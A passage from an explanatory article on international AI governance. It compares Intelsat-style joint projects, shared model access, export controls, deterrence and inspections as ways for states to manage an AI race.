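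Votes matched each member's share of the investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent. Important decisions needed votes totalling at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the other members couldn't outvote the United States, but it needed the support of some of them. From 1973, a permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. For an AI project, a similar rule could give the United States enough influence to take part while letting its partners block the release of a dangerous model.

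Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join Intelsat if it paid its share. China joined in 1977, but the Soviet Union created a rival organisation, Intersputnik, and joined Intelsat only in 1991. An AI project with open membership might likewise attract some rival countries and lead others to build their own. Competing satellite networks did little harm, but a competing AI project would restart the AI race.

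Intelsat is a less useful guide to security, because its members couldn't copy a satellite as they could an AI model. An AI project could encrypt the model's parameters and split the key among nine members so that any five could decrypt them together. A thief would have to steal five pieces of the key. But if five members left in a dispute, the remaining four couldn't use the model. The split key also protects only stored copies, since a data centre has to decrypt the model to run it. Whoever controls the data centre would have the best chance of stealing the model. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, so other members might have to rely on machines under American control.

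A simpler version would share access to a model instead of its development. The country with the model would guarantee others a certain amount of its output, for medical research or finding flaws in their software. The supplier would give away less, but it could cut off a member during a dispute, and members would have no say in what it builds next.

A joint project would reduce the reward for winning alone, which drives the race in the simple payoff table, and would let members watch the work from the inside. The hardest part is persuading the leader to give up its lead. In 1946, the United States offered to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority, with no veto over punishments for cheating, and to surrender its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI project that included both the United States and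 China would face the same dispute about who gives up what first. It would also concentrate the most dangerous research in one organisation, where a single mistake could affect every member.

### Trust, detection and the size of a lead

The table compares what each approach has to assume about the world to succeed.

| Approach | Trust | Detection | Size of a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic coalition | High among members, low towards rivals | Members can find smuggled chips and leaks | Large enough to last until new equipment is in service |
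| Deterrence by sabotage | Low, but each side believes the other's threats | Rivals notice a bid for dominance early | Small enough for a rival to act in time |
| Agreed restraint | Enough to accept inspections | Inspectors find cheating before it becomes decisive | Small enough that both sides gain from stopping |
| Joint project | High, including over money and secrets | Members can find secret projects elsewhere | The leader will share it |

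Governments can mix these approaches, and the United States already does. It tightened its chip rules the same month that Trump and Xi discussed safeguards. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

Some of these policies undermine each other when combined. Strict export controls give Beijing a reason to refuse a count of China's chips, because an honest count would include smuggled chips and might expose the people who supplied them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections, because a state that can prove its project is harmless is less likely to be attacked. But inspections would also show a rival exactly where the most important data centres are and how they work.
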